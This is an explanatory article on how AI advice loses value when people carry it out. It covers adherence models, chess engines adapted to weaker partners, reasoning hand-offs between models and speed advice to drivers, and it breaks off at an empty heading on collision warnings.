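# AI models as agents and as advisers: why advice can lose value when people carry it out

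## What changes when a person carries out the model's decision

An AI model acts as an agent when it carries out a task itself, for instance by operating software. It acts as an adviser when it tells a person what to do and the person decides whether and how to do it. Large language models, programs that learn from text and work in ordinary language, now serve in both roles, often on the same kind of task, but their results can differ a good deal between the two. A model that fixes most faults when it makes the repairs itself may fix far fewer when it has to talk a person through them, and a person with a very good adviser may do only a little better than a person with none.

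For example, a phone may have lost its mobile data because airplane mode is on and roaming is off in the operator's records. A model with access to both the phone and the records can read the phone's status, turn off airplane mode, enable roaming and check that the connection is back. As an adviser, it has to ask the owner what the status bar shows, explain where the airplane mode switch is, and wait to hear what happened. The diagnosis is the same in both cases, but the owner may misreport an icon, open the wrong menu or lose patience.

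*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. In its ordinary mode, the model can change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone. The customer is a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person and has its own set of phone controls. In the "no-user" mode, the model receives a written ticket with the problem and the criteria for success, and it operates everything, including the phone. Both modes use the same scoring rule, which checks the final state of the phone and the account. Another mode gives the model the full list of correct steps at the start, so its remaining task is mostly to get the customer to do their part. Comparing the modes separates failures to work out the repair from failures to get someone else to carry it out.

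Even if a model does better with the controls, there may be reasons to keep a person in between. Sometimes there is no choice, since a support line cannot operate a customer's phone. In other settings, organisations often prefer advice because it keeps a person in control of the final decision (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*). People also seem to prefer this arrangement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants declined to let an AI act more often than they declined to take its advice on the same tasks.

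### From the situation to the result

Advice has to pass through several steps before it does any good. The person describes the situation, and the model answers based on that description. The person then reads the answer, decides what to do and acts. The result depends on that action, even when it differs from what the model advised.

Each step can go wrong on its own. If a phone has Wi-Fi but no mobile data and its owner writes "no internet", the model will look for the wrong fault. A correct answer can also arrive too late, after the owner has bought a new SIM card. An agent also depends on a chain of steps, but the chain is shorter, and the agent can check what each step did to the phone before taking the next, while an adviser has only what the person reports.

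Medical informatics calls this structure an "information value chain." In *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, Bowden and Coiera (2017) use the term for the path from a clinician opening an electronic record, through retrieving information, making a decision, and ordering a test or a drug, to a change in the patient's outcome. Each stage depends on the one before, and moving to the next is never certain. Bowden and Coiera conclude that evaluators should measure at several points along the chain. If patients do no better after a hospital installs a new record system, measuring outcomes alone cannot show whether the records are poor or whether they are excellent but some obstacle in the hospital keeps clinicians from acting on them.

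In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the course of action it leads to, minus the expected value of carrying on as before. Information that changes nothing therefore has a value of zero, as *The medium, the message and the measure* points out for telehealth. A correct instruction is worth nothing if the phone's owner never follows it. Even one that the owner understands well and follows faithfully is worth nothing if they were about to do the same thing anyway.

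### The measures

Standalone performance is how well the model does the task when it decides and acts without a person in between. Most published test scores measure this. Regulators also use the term. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, US guidance for makers of software that marks up medical scans, has separate headings for standalone performance and clinical performance.

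The human baseline is how well people do the same task without the model. The comparison is fair only if conditions match, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for the same instructions, response format and access to tools. People working without the model may still have other help. In tests of whether AI makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build, the group without AI often has basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). A group with a search engine will usually do better than a group with nothing, which leaves less room for the model to improve results.

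Advised performance is how well people do when the model advises and they decide and act. A trial can average over everyone who was offered the model, including those who never opened it, or estimate the effect on those who used it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both, and describes the average over everyone as the right one for policy questions about wide deployment, where uptake will vary.

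With these three numbers the comparisons are simple arithmetic:

- uplift = advised performance − human baseline (some studies divide instead of subtracting)
- share of the gap recovered = (advised performance − human baseline) ÷ (standalone performance − human baseline)
- complementarity = advised performance is higher than both the human baseline and standalone performance

Safety researchers often use "uplift" to mean the extra capability that AI gives someone planning harm. Others use it for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement. As used here, uplift can be zero or negative.

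The share of the gap recovered is meaningful only when the model alone does better than the person alone. It is 0 when advice adds nothing and 1 when advised people do as well as the model alone. The ratio comes from work on pairs of models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues, who in 2023 asked how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weaker model supervises its training. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, apply it to a cheap model that does the work and consults a stronger one. The cheap model takes the place of the person in the arrangement studied here. When the model and the person perform almost equally well, the gap in the denominator is tiny, so a one-point change in advised performance can change the share a lot.

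Complementarity is much harder to achieve than uplift. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats uplift, meaning that the person does better with the model than without it, as the minimum. It points out that this is easy to reach when the model is more accurate than the person, because the person can just follow every recommendation. But then it is unclear why the person is there, apart from legal and ethical reasons. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of complementarity, which requires the pair's error to be strictly lower than both the person's error and the model's error when each works alone.

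Adherence, finally, is the share of recommendations that the person follows. The word comes from medicine, where it describes how far patients keep to an agreed treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give it a mathematical form. They call a rule that says which action to take in each situation a policy. The person has a habitual policy, the algorithm recommends another, and what happens in practice is a mixture of the two:

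policy in effect = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

where θ, the adherence level, runs from 0 to 1. An algorithm's designer who assumes θ = 1 is designing for a person who does not exist in most workplaces.

Adherence is harder to measure than to define, because a person who does what the model recommended might have done it anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance using only the cases where the person's own judgement differs from the model's recommendation. Counting all cases can greatly overstate reliance. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the model is right 90% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 58% of cases (54% both right, 4% both wrong), so a person who never looked at the advice would appear to follow it more than half the time.

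### A worked example

In an invented example with the same two accuracies, standalone performance is 90% and the human baseline is 60%, a gap of 30 points. The advice arrives in time with probability 0.9. If it does, the person understands it with probability 0.8, and if they understand it, they follow it with probability 0.7. If any of these steps fails, the person relies on their own judgement.

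The advice then takes effect in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 of cases, or 50.4%. In those cases the person does as well as the model, and in the other 49.6% they do as well as they would have alone:

advised performance = 0.504 × 90% + 0.496 × 60% ≈ 75.1%

Uplift is about 15 points, and the share of the gap recovered is 50.4%. In this simple model, that share always equals the rate at which advice takes effect, whatever the two accuracies are. None of the three links looks especially weak, but together they lose about half of what the model could have contributed.

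The table changes one number at a time and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Advice takes effect | Advised performance | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 75.1% | 15.1 points |
| Advice always arrives in time | 56.0% | 76.8% | 16.8 points |
| The person always understands it | 63.0% | 78.9% | 18.9 points |
| The person always follows what they understand | 72.0% | 81.6% | 21.6 points |
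| The model is always right | 50.4% | 80.2% | 20.2 points |

Getting people to follow all the advice they understand adds six and a half points, even when the model is still wrong one time in ten, while making the model perfect adds about five. A comparison of standalone performance would make the perfect model look like a much bigger advance, because its score rises by ten points and better adherence does not affect that score.

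This calculation assumes that whether advice takes effect does not depend on whether the advice is right or on whether the person would have been right alone. If advice mostly fails to take effect in the hard cases, the person's own answers in those cases will be right less than 60% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a more general formula, with separate rates for following correct and incorrect advice. Setting both to 50.4% again gives 75.1%. With unrelated errors on a yes-or-no task, only the model is right in 36 of every 100 cases, and only the person is right in 6. The advice corrects the person in about 18 of the 36 and misleads them in about 3 of the 6, for a net gain of 15 correct answers. People may well accept right and wrong advice at different rates, which would raise or lower the result.

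The example also treats every case as a single decision. In a task with many steps, partly following a plan can produce a worse result than either policy alone, or a better result than both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct cases of each kind.

### What the person may know

Under the simple assumption, advised performance is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, so it can never exceed 90%. Adding a person could then never improve on a stronger model. That conclusion fails when the person knows something that the model does not and uses it to decide when to depart from the advice. In the example, a person who could somehow recognise the 6 cases where only they are right, and followed the model in the rest, would reach 96%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that, when there are more than two options, exchanging information can also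 lead the pair to an answer that neither had proposed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a body of information as the most that it could reduce expected loss if somebody used it perfectly. The value an advising model adds is the value of its information and the person's together, minus the value of the person's alone. This added value can be much smaller or much larger than the model's standalone value. It is close to zero when the model has worked from the same test results that a doctor has already read, however accurate the model is on its own. It can exceed the standalone value when a disease is very rare and a doctor should treat only above a certain level of confidence. The model's reading of the laboratory data and the doctor's observations at the bedside may each be too weak to justify treatment alone, but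 strong enough together.

Added value in this sense is an upper limit on how much advice can improve decisions. Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for imperfect use, for instance when a doctor counts the same test result twice, once from the chart and once through the model's recommendation. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the added value.

People are sometimes right to depart from a model's recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where a program recommended a box size for each order but had no data on whether the items would fold or compress. The workers could see that some would, and packed those orders into smaller boxes than it recommended.

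## Recommendations that only a strong player can follow up

The workers at Alibaba did well to ignore some of their program's advice. But a person can also end up worse off by following a sound recommendation if they do not then take the later steps it depends on.

In an invented example, a model can restore a phone's connection either by erasing the network settings and re-entering the operator's details or by going through a few switches in the menu. When the model does the work itself, erasing the settings succeeds 95% of the time and the switches succeed 80% of the time. When the owner does it, the figures fall to 40% and 75%, because many owners mistype something or give up halfway. The model should therefore erase the settings when it acts as an agent but recommend the switches when it acts as an adviser.

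*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how chess players routinely take recommendations from engines, programs that play far better than any human, and then find they cannot follow them up.

### A model of partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence formula is part of a larger model of a series of decisions. The model builds on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such tasks. At each step, the world is in one of several states. The person chooses an action, collects a reward (possibly zero) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With λ = 0.5, a reward counts half if it comes one step later and a quarter if two steps later. A policy's return is the average total of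 discounted rewards under that policy.

The value of an action then has two parts:

value of an action = expected reward now + λ × expected value of the next state

The value of the next state depends on who acts from then on and how well. Standard methods assume that the best possible policy takes over. If a person who follows only some of the advice takes over instead, the calculated values are too high. The error may be large for one action and small for another, so the action with the highest calculated value may not be the best one to recommend.

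At every step the person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise acts out of habit. This probability doesn't depend on what they did at the previous step. The model doesn't include their reasons for departing from the advice, such as distrust or better information.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate this with an example that has five states. They number the states and suggest that one could stand for a newly introduced treatment; the other hospital labels used here are not theirs. A doctor gives a patient either a new treatment or the usual one. Each treatment needs a follow-up, and the doctor's choice of follow-up leads to either permanent recovery or permanent relapse. The new treatment brings a reward of 0.1, recovery brings 1 in every period, and everything else brings 0.

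The doctor habitually gives the usual treatment and follows it up correctly. Recovery then starts two steps after the first decision, so with λ = 0.5 the return is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ... = 0.50. The algorithm recommends the new treatment with its correct follow-up, which also leads to recovery and earns the extra reward one step in, for a return of 0.55. But the doctor has no practice with the new treatment and would, out of habit, choose a follow-up that leads to relapse. This habit does no harm as long as the doctor never uses the new treatment.

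For a patient on the usual treatment, the recommended plan specifies the follow-up that leads to relapse. This flaw does not lower the plan's return under perfect adherence, because no patient then gets the usual treatment, so the plan still counts as optimal.

Now suppose that the doctor follows 90% of the recommendations. Of every 100 patients, 81 get the new treatment and the correct follow-up. Another 9 get the new treatment and then the doctor's habitual follow-up, and relapse. A further 9 get the usual treatment and then the algorithm's follow-up, and relapse too. The last one gets the usual care from start to finish. So 18 patients relapse, where none would have relapsed under the doctor's habits or under the full plan. The return is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.455, which is lower than the 0.50 that the doctor achieved without advice. At 50% adherence it is 0.275. The general formula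 is

return = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

so the advice does harm whenever the doctor follows some of it but less than 95%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also derive a threshold of 0.90 for a more careful plan, which still recommends the new treatment but gives the correct follow-up for patients on the usual one. At adherence level θ, its return is 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), so it still does harm at any level between 0 and 90%. This plan is more realistic than the other because common solution methods find the best action for every state, including states that nobody should reach.

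| Adherence | Plan with the flaw | Careful plan | Either plan, if the doctor follows all of it or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.525 |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column describes a doctor who decides once per patient whether to follow the plan and then sticks to that decision. The return is then a weighted average of 0.55 and 0.50, so it rises with every extra patient on the plan. The losses in the other columns come entirely from switching partway. A hospital that knew only that its doctors followed 90% of recommendations could not tell whether the system was helping or hurting them.

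### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%. They use the same case and let the discount factor approach 1, so that the long future after recovery or relapse outweighs the small reward for the new treatment. With λ = 0.99, following the careful plan exactly gains about 0.1 over the doctor's return of 98. A doctor who follows it 99% of the time loses about 0.9, and breaking even requires 99.9% adherence.

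The theorem concerns the absolute size of the loss, and the returns themselves grow without limit as λ approaches 1. As a proportion, the doctor's loss in this example is never more than half of the return without advice. The proportional losses are smaller still in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's two larger simulations. One is a stylised model of drug dosing, with five levels of health and a state for death. If the doctor habitually prescribes low doses, recommending the plan that is best under perfect adherence loses at most 6.5% of the return that the best advice for the doctor's actual adherence level would have achieved. The loss is about 1% for habitual medium doses and close to zero for high doses. In the other simulation, a model of machine maintenance, the loss reaches 13.3% when the operator's habit is never to repair anything. The harm from partial adherence therefore depends heavily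 on what people do when they are not following the advice.

The problem disappears when one decision has no effect on the next. If a doctor makes one choice for each of a series of unrelated patients, the best action is also the best recommendation at every adherence level, and low adherence only reduces the benefit.

Partial adherence can also beat both policies. Suppose the state labelled relapse is really better than recovery and is worth 2 per period. The doctor's habitual follow-up to the new treatment is then correct, but it goes untried because the doctor never uses that treatment. The algorithm recommends the treatment and then the inferior follow-up. A doctor who follows half of the algorithm's advice gets a return of 0.775, against 0.50 from habit alone and 0.55 from the algorithm's plan alone. The policies complement each other because each happens to contain part of a good plan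 that the other lacks. The best plan, the new treatment and then the doctor's habitual follow-up, would return 1.05. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that partial adherence cannot beat both policies when either is already optimal.

In this model, a designer who knows the adherence level can avoid the harm. The designer replaces the effect of each recommendation with a mixture of the effects of following it and of acting from habit, then solves the new problem as usual. The resulting advice never does worse than the person's habits, because recommending those habits is always an option. In the hospital case, the advice is to keep those habits when adherence is below 90%. If the designer knows only a range for adherence, planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best guaranteed result.

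Later work relaxes the simplifying assumption of a single fixed θ. The algorithm in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) learns the adherence level while it gives advice. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), Pulick and Carpenter let a patient's adherence change with past recommendations and with how far the patient followed them. People may also compromise between the advice and their habit, as when a driver speeds up by less than an assistance system suggests. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models this by assigning a probability to every action the person might take, given the advice and the situation.

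### Strong engines with weak partners

Hypothetical hospital cases show that the best action can be bad advice, but they don't show whether this matters in a task of realistic complexity. Chess is convenient for testing this because engines can measure how good each move is, and millions of recorded human games are available to learn from.

Hamade and colleagues paired a strong chess program, Leela, with a weak one, Maia. Leela is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and they used a small version that still plays above human level. Maia learned from tens of millions of human games to play the moves that people of a given strength would play. Most of the experiments used a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

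The experiments used two set-ups, each with two teams of one strong and one weak player. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult, so the strong partner has to leave positions that the weak one can handle. In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. This is closer to advice, since the strong partner narrows the options and the weak one decides. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often picks inferior moves because they suit a weaker partner better.

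Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner that take the weak one into account:

- The tree agent searches through future positions as Leela does, but uses only Maia's predictions of which moves come next and who is likely to win.
- The expector agent looks a move or so ahead, simulates what the weak players would probably do, and picks the option with the best average chance of winning.
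- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

Each agent then played with a Maia as its partner against Leela, which was partnered with an identical Maia. The table gives win shares, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means equal strength. The last column gives the results of ordinary games against Leela, without partners.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
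|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela when both sides had a weak partner but lost heavily to it when they played alone, so anyone choosing an adviser by standalone performance would have chosen Leela. The tree agent was the best brain, though it almost never won on its own. The bottom row shows that resembling the partner is not enough for a weak player to do as well.

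The expector played slightly weaker moves than Leela in their tag-team games, but its partner played better than Leela's. The expector gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. Its partner gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The 0.84-point difference between the partners was four times the 0.21-point difference between the expector and Leela.

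Part of that difference, however, came from tricking the Maia on the other team into mistakes. Hamade and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the expector. One that could only trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and one that could only help its own partner scored 57%, still a win over a much stronger engine. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse, and its gains came at least partly from the other side's mistakes. An adviser to a doctor or a phone's owner has no weak opponent to trick, so 57% is the more relevant figure.

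The agents' success also depended on how closely their partner matched the one they were designed for. An expector designed for the weak Maia fell from a score of 66.5% to 53% when paired with a Maia that imitates stronger players, and the tree agent fell to 41.5%. With 23 versions of Maia that imitate individual people, an expector that used a generic model of players at a similar level had a median score of 53% and was clearly ahead of Leela in 18 of the 23 cases. It lost, scoring 44%, when its partner was a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was similar in strength but played in a very different style.

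None of these partners was human. Maia predicts human moves well, but unlike a person, it does not get tired, learn during a game or wonder why its partner chose a knight. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players for later work.

### A test with human players

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 256 million chess positions from Lichess to predict which move a player of a given rating would make and how likely the player was to win from there. Their method recommends the move with the highest predicted chance of winning when the player carries on alone. They show that this is the best possible choice if the adviser can step in only once per game. They compared it with the top choice of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which picks moves assuming near-perfect play afterwards.

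In simulations from randomly chosen positions, players rated 800, near the bottom of the scale, won just over 2% more often with recommendations that allowed for their level than with Stockfish's. Strong players, rated 2400, won about 0.3% more often. Detecting differences this small with real players would take tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues picked 100 positions in which their program predicted an advantage of at least 20% over both Stockfish's move and an ordinary human one.

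Twenty players from local chess clubs played 600 games from these positions. Each game started with the ordinary human move, Stockfish's move or the move fitted to the player's level already made, and the participant played on against a program of about their own strength. For players rated under 2000, the fitted move did significantly better than both alternatives, and for the weakest group its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 35%. For players above 2000, Narayanan and colleagues found no difference between the fitted move and Stockfish's. The strongest participants could evidently follow up Stockfish's moves better than predicted.

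The players in this experiment could not reject the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board. This isolates the effect of how they played afterwards. Stockfish's move still led to worse results for the weaker players. The selected positions show that the effect is real and sometimes large, while the random ones suggest that any single recommendation usually does little harm.

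How often the adviser chooses the move also matters. When Narayanan and colleagues simulated whole games, the fitted moves did better than Stockfish's for players rated 800 as long as the adviser chose no more than about half of the moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5%. Above those limits, Stockfish's moves won more because Stockfish was making much of the follow-up itself, which made its assumption of strong play more accurate. Advice that assumes expert follow-up is therefore most likely to fail people who consult the model once and then continue on their own.

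### How hard engine lines are to follow

An engine usually gives more than one move. It shows a line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, and a number for how far ahead one side is, in hundredths of a pawn. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how many players could find such a line for themselves. The calculation starts from the gap between the best and second-best move at each turn. A large gap makes the best move easy to spot, and a stronger player can spot it when the gap is smaller:

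probability of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap ÷ resolution))

The resolution is the smallest difference between moves that a player can reliably see. Barthelemy sets it at 100 hundredths of a pawn for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. Multiplying the probabilities of finding each move in a line gives the chance of finding the whole line. The line's entropy expresses that chance in bits. Four bits means a chance of one in 16, and each further bit halves it.

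Suppose the best move is 0.2 pawns better than the next best at each of eight turns, four for each side. A beginner has a 55% chance of finding each move and a 0.8% chance of finding the whole line, while an expert's chances are 88% and 36%. The engine prints the same line and evaluation for both.

Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, with lines of eight turns. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, or a chance of roughly one in 100. For experts, it began at around 4 bits, fell in the middle of the game and rose towards the end. Even experts had trouble when neither side was clearly ahead, and in 64% of the positions the advantage was less than one pawn. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players and that engines should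 adapt them to the player's skill.

These are calculations from assumed skill levels, and no beginner tried to play the lines. The entropy measure also exaggerates the practical problem when the two best moves are nearly equal. It rates such a position as hard, but choosing the second-best move there loses almost nothing. A recommendation is dangerous when the right continuation is hard to find and missing it does serious harm, as with the follow-up to the new treatment in the hospital case, and entropy measures only how hard the continuation is to find.

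### Unfinished reasoning from a stronger model

Language models have a similar difficulty when one has to continue another's work. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten fairly small open models the first 20% to 80% of the reasoning in a stronger model's correct solution and asked them to finish it. Each model was given only problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts on its own. With this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten. On its own set of hard problems, each model solved between 20% and 35%. It made no difference when the help came from the model whose solutions the weaker one had learned from.

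The results for programming problems were higher, up to 47% on the shared set. But Li and Goyal found that most of the partial solutions there already contained the answer, so the weaker model had little left to work out.

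## Delay between the advice and the action

Advice can become wrong before a person carries it out if the situation keeps changing. By the time a driver has heard a recommended speed and reached it, the traffic light ahead may have changed, and a speed that was right when the program calculated it may be wrong. A patient's condition can also change during the delay, whereas a chess position stays the same while the player thinks.

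The delay has three parts: the person has to notice the advice, decide what to do about it, and carry it out. Noticing may take a fraction of a second for a spoken warning and days for an email. In carrying out a decision, even a prompt pilot needs about three seconds to bring an airliner from level flight into a normal descent. Shortening one part does not shorten the others. A louder alarm helps a doctor who has not noticed an alert, but not one who is waiting for a blood test before deciding. An automatic system mostly avoids the first two parts, though it still needs time to receive data and move the machine.

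*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) simulates aircraft avoiding each other after different response delays. The delay is 1 second for an unmanned aircraft that responds automatically, 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot (including the radio link in both directions), and 12 seconds in a third scenario. Another version draws the delay at random, with an average of 4 seconds and a 1.4% chance of more than 12.

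### A simple decay model

Suppose that the right action changes every 20 seconds on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. Then

chance that the advice still applies = e^(−delay ÷ 20 seconds)

If the right action changes every 20 seconds on average, advice still applies 78% of the time when the person carries it out after 5 seconds, and 37% of the time after 20 seconds. For the three aircraft delays of 1, 4 and 12 seconds, it would still apply 95%, 82% and 55% of the time. These percentages depend only on the ratio of the delay to the average time between changes, so advice carried out after 5 hours also applies 78% of the time if the right treatment for a patient changes every 20 hours on average.

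The total delay is the sum of the time spent noticing, deciding and acting, so saving a second on any of them helps equally. In this example, each second saved raises the chance that the advice still applies by about 5% in relative terms.

An adviser can allow for delay when the changes during it are predictable. For example, if a light will stay green for another eight seconds, advice to drive through it becomes dangerous after that. An adviser that knows the light's schedule and the driver's usual delay can take both into account. It cannot do this for random changes, but it can choose instructions that are less affected by them.

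### Fewer and coarser instructions

In another invented example, an adviser can give a driver either a precise speed or a rough one. The precise speed stays right for an average of 20 seconds. The rough one stays right for an average of 120 seconds but achieves only 90% of the possible benefit. The table shows how much of the possible benefit each instruction delivers when the driver acts on it, assuming an instruction is worth nothing once it no longer applies.

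| Delay | Precise speed | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99.5% | 89.9% |
| 2.5 seconds | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| 5 seconds | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| 20 seconds | 36.8% | 76.2% |

An automatic controller should use the precise speed, and a driver who needs more than about two and a half seconds to act on the advice should get the rough one.

An instruction can also continue to go out of date while the driver follows it. With a 5-second delay, a precise speed that the adviser replaces every 2 seconds is right 74% of the time, but few people could keep up with instructions that arrive faster than they can act. If the adviser replaces the precise speed every 10 seconds, the driver can follow it more easily, but it is right only 61% of the time. The rough speed, replaced every 10 seconds, delivers 83% of the possible benefit. The adviser therefore has to choose instructions that stay useful for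 longer, as well as give them less often.

Sridhar and Cathy Wu designed speed advice for drivers to reduce traffic congestion. Earlier programs could ease congestion by setting the speed of automated vehicles, but they made no allowance for human reaction times, according to *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024). Sridhar and Wu's "piecewise constant" policy advises one speed for a fixed period, then picks the next. It chooses the speed that works best if the driver keeps to it for the whole period.

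*PeRP* (2023), which builds on this method, estimates that people need about 2 to 3 seconds to perceive and act on a driving instruction. It advises a speed rather than an acceleration because people find a speed easier to follow. The original method assumes that drivers follow the advice exactly, but real drivers tend to settle somewhat above or below the advised speed.

*Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a driving-simulator study, held each recommendation for 5, 7 or 10 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond loses half of a 5-second hold but only a quarter of a 10-second one. Some of the policies in the study also observed the driver and adjusted the advice. The series of speeds they recommended could differ from the intended one, so that the driver's expected responses would produce the intended one.

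### One algorithm, with and without a driver

Researchers have tested programs that calculate how fast a car should approach a traffic light, with the program either advising the driver or controlling the car. The light broadcasts when it will change, and the program calculates the speed that uses the least fuel. This usually means slowing early so that the car reaches the light as it turns green and does not have to accelerate from a standstill.

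In *Field Testing of Eco-Speed Control Using V2I Communication*, Rakha, Chen and colleagues (2016) had 32 people drive through a junction on a test road in Virginia, 64 times each. The car entered the test zone at 40 mph, 250 metres before a red light that had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds left. Drivers were given either no information, a spoken countdown to the green light, or a spoken target speed. In a fourth condition, the car controlled its own speed while the driver steered. The spoken messages came every 2 seconds, to allow 1.5 seconds for the driver's reaction and half a second for communication. The automatic system updated its target speed every tenth of a second.

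Compared with driving without information, the countdown saved 18.3% of fuel on average, the spoken speed advice 27.7% and automatic control 37.8%. The spoken advice therefore recovered 73% of the gap between the human baseline (driving without information) and standalone performance (automatic control). The table shows these results by the time left on the red light, averaged across uphill and downhill driving.

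| Red time left | Countdown | Spoken speed | Automatic | Share of the gap recovered by spoken speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 34.2% | 35.6% | 36.7% | 97% |
| 15 seconds | 25.6% | 34.5% | 47.1% | 73% |
| 20 seconds | 5.8% | 22.7% | 35.2% | 65% |
| 25 seconds | 7.5% | 18.1% | 32.4% | 56% |

With 10 seconds left on the red light, the best plan was to stay at 40 mph, and advised drivers did almost as well as the automatic system. With longer reds, they had to slow down by the right amount and then hold a lower speed. In one example with 20 seconds left, the automatic car slowed to about 20 mph and stayed there, while the advised driver slowed and then had to speed up again. This pattern fits the argument for long-lasting instructions. However, a changing target also demands more skill and attention, and the trial did not separate their effects from the effect of delay.

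The countdown stays useful for longer than a target speed because a driver who has heard "20 seconds" can keep counting. Most drivers found the countdown easy to understand, and 72% ranked it first for helping them decide how to proceed. But they had to work out the speed themselves, and the countdown saved little fuel when the light had 20 or 25 seconds left. Most drivers found the target speed very hard to follow, and 84% thought it was the worst condition for saving fuel, although it saved more on average than the countdown.

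Advice produced a much smaller benefit in the US GlidePath trial. *GlidePath* (Wu, Barth and Boriboonsomsin, 2017) compared driving without advice, driving with a recommended band of speeds shown on the speedometer, and automatic speed control. The car approached the traffic light at 20 or 25 mph and entered the test zone at twelve points in the light's 60-second cycle. Four drivers made the manual runs, and there were 216 runs in total, including the automatic ones. Wu and colleagues calculated fuel use from the recorded speeds, using the median driver for each combination of speed and timing.

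| Approach speed | No information | Display | Automatic | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 93.7 g/mile | 93.5 g/mile | 71.6 g/mile | 1% |
| 25 mph | 108.2 g/mile | 99.2 g/mile | 87.7 g/mile | 44% |

At 20 mph, one of the twelve timings accounts for most of the failure. When the car entered 7 seconds into the green phase, the median driver without information just got through on yellow and used 60.9 grams of fuel per mile. The display recommended speeding up, but the median driver who saw it did not follow the advice closely enough at the start. The system recalculated, and the driver had to stop. Fuel use rose to 111.1 grams per mile, and the trip took 49 seconds instead of 32.5. This loss almost cancelled the combined savings at the other eleven timings. Without it, the display would have recovered about 20% of the gap.

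The automatic system also got through lights that the median driver missed in both manual conditions. When it entered 12 seconds into the green phase at 25 mph, it sped up at once and finished in 22 seconds, while drivers with and without the display stopped and took about a minute. Advice to speed up is useful only briefly, and a driver who hesitates for a few seconds can end up stopping at the light instead of saving a little time.

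The GlidePath numbers are less reliable than those of Rakha and colleagues because the automatic condition had only one run per combination, with a trained driver, and four drivers are too few to show how people in general would respond. IBEC slides on transport technology describe an earlier test of a similar display at the same site, which found average fuel savings of 2.5% at 20 mph, 18.1% at 25 mph, and between 6% and 11% at higher speeds. Drivers in that test also found the recommended speed distracting and hard to follow.

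### Collision warnings that allow for reaction time

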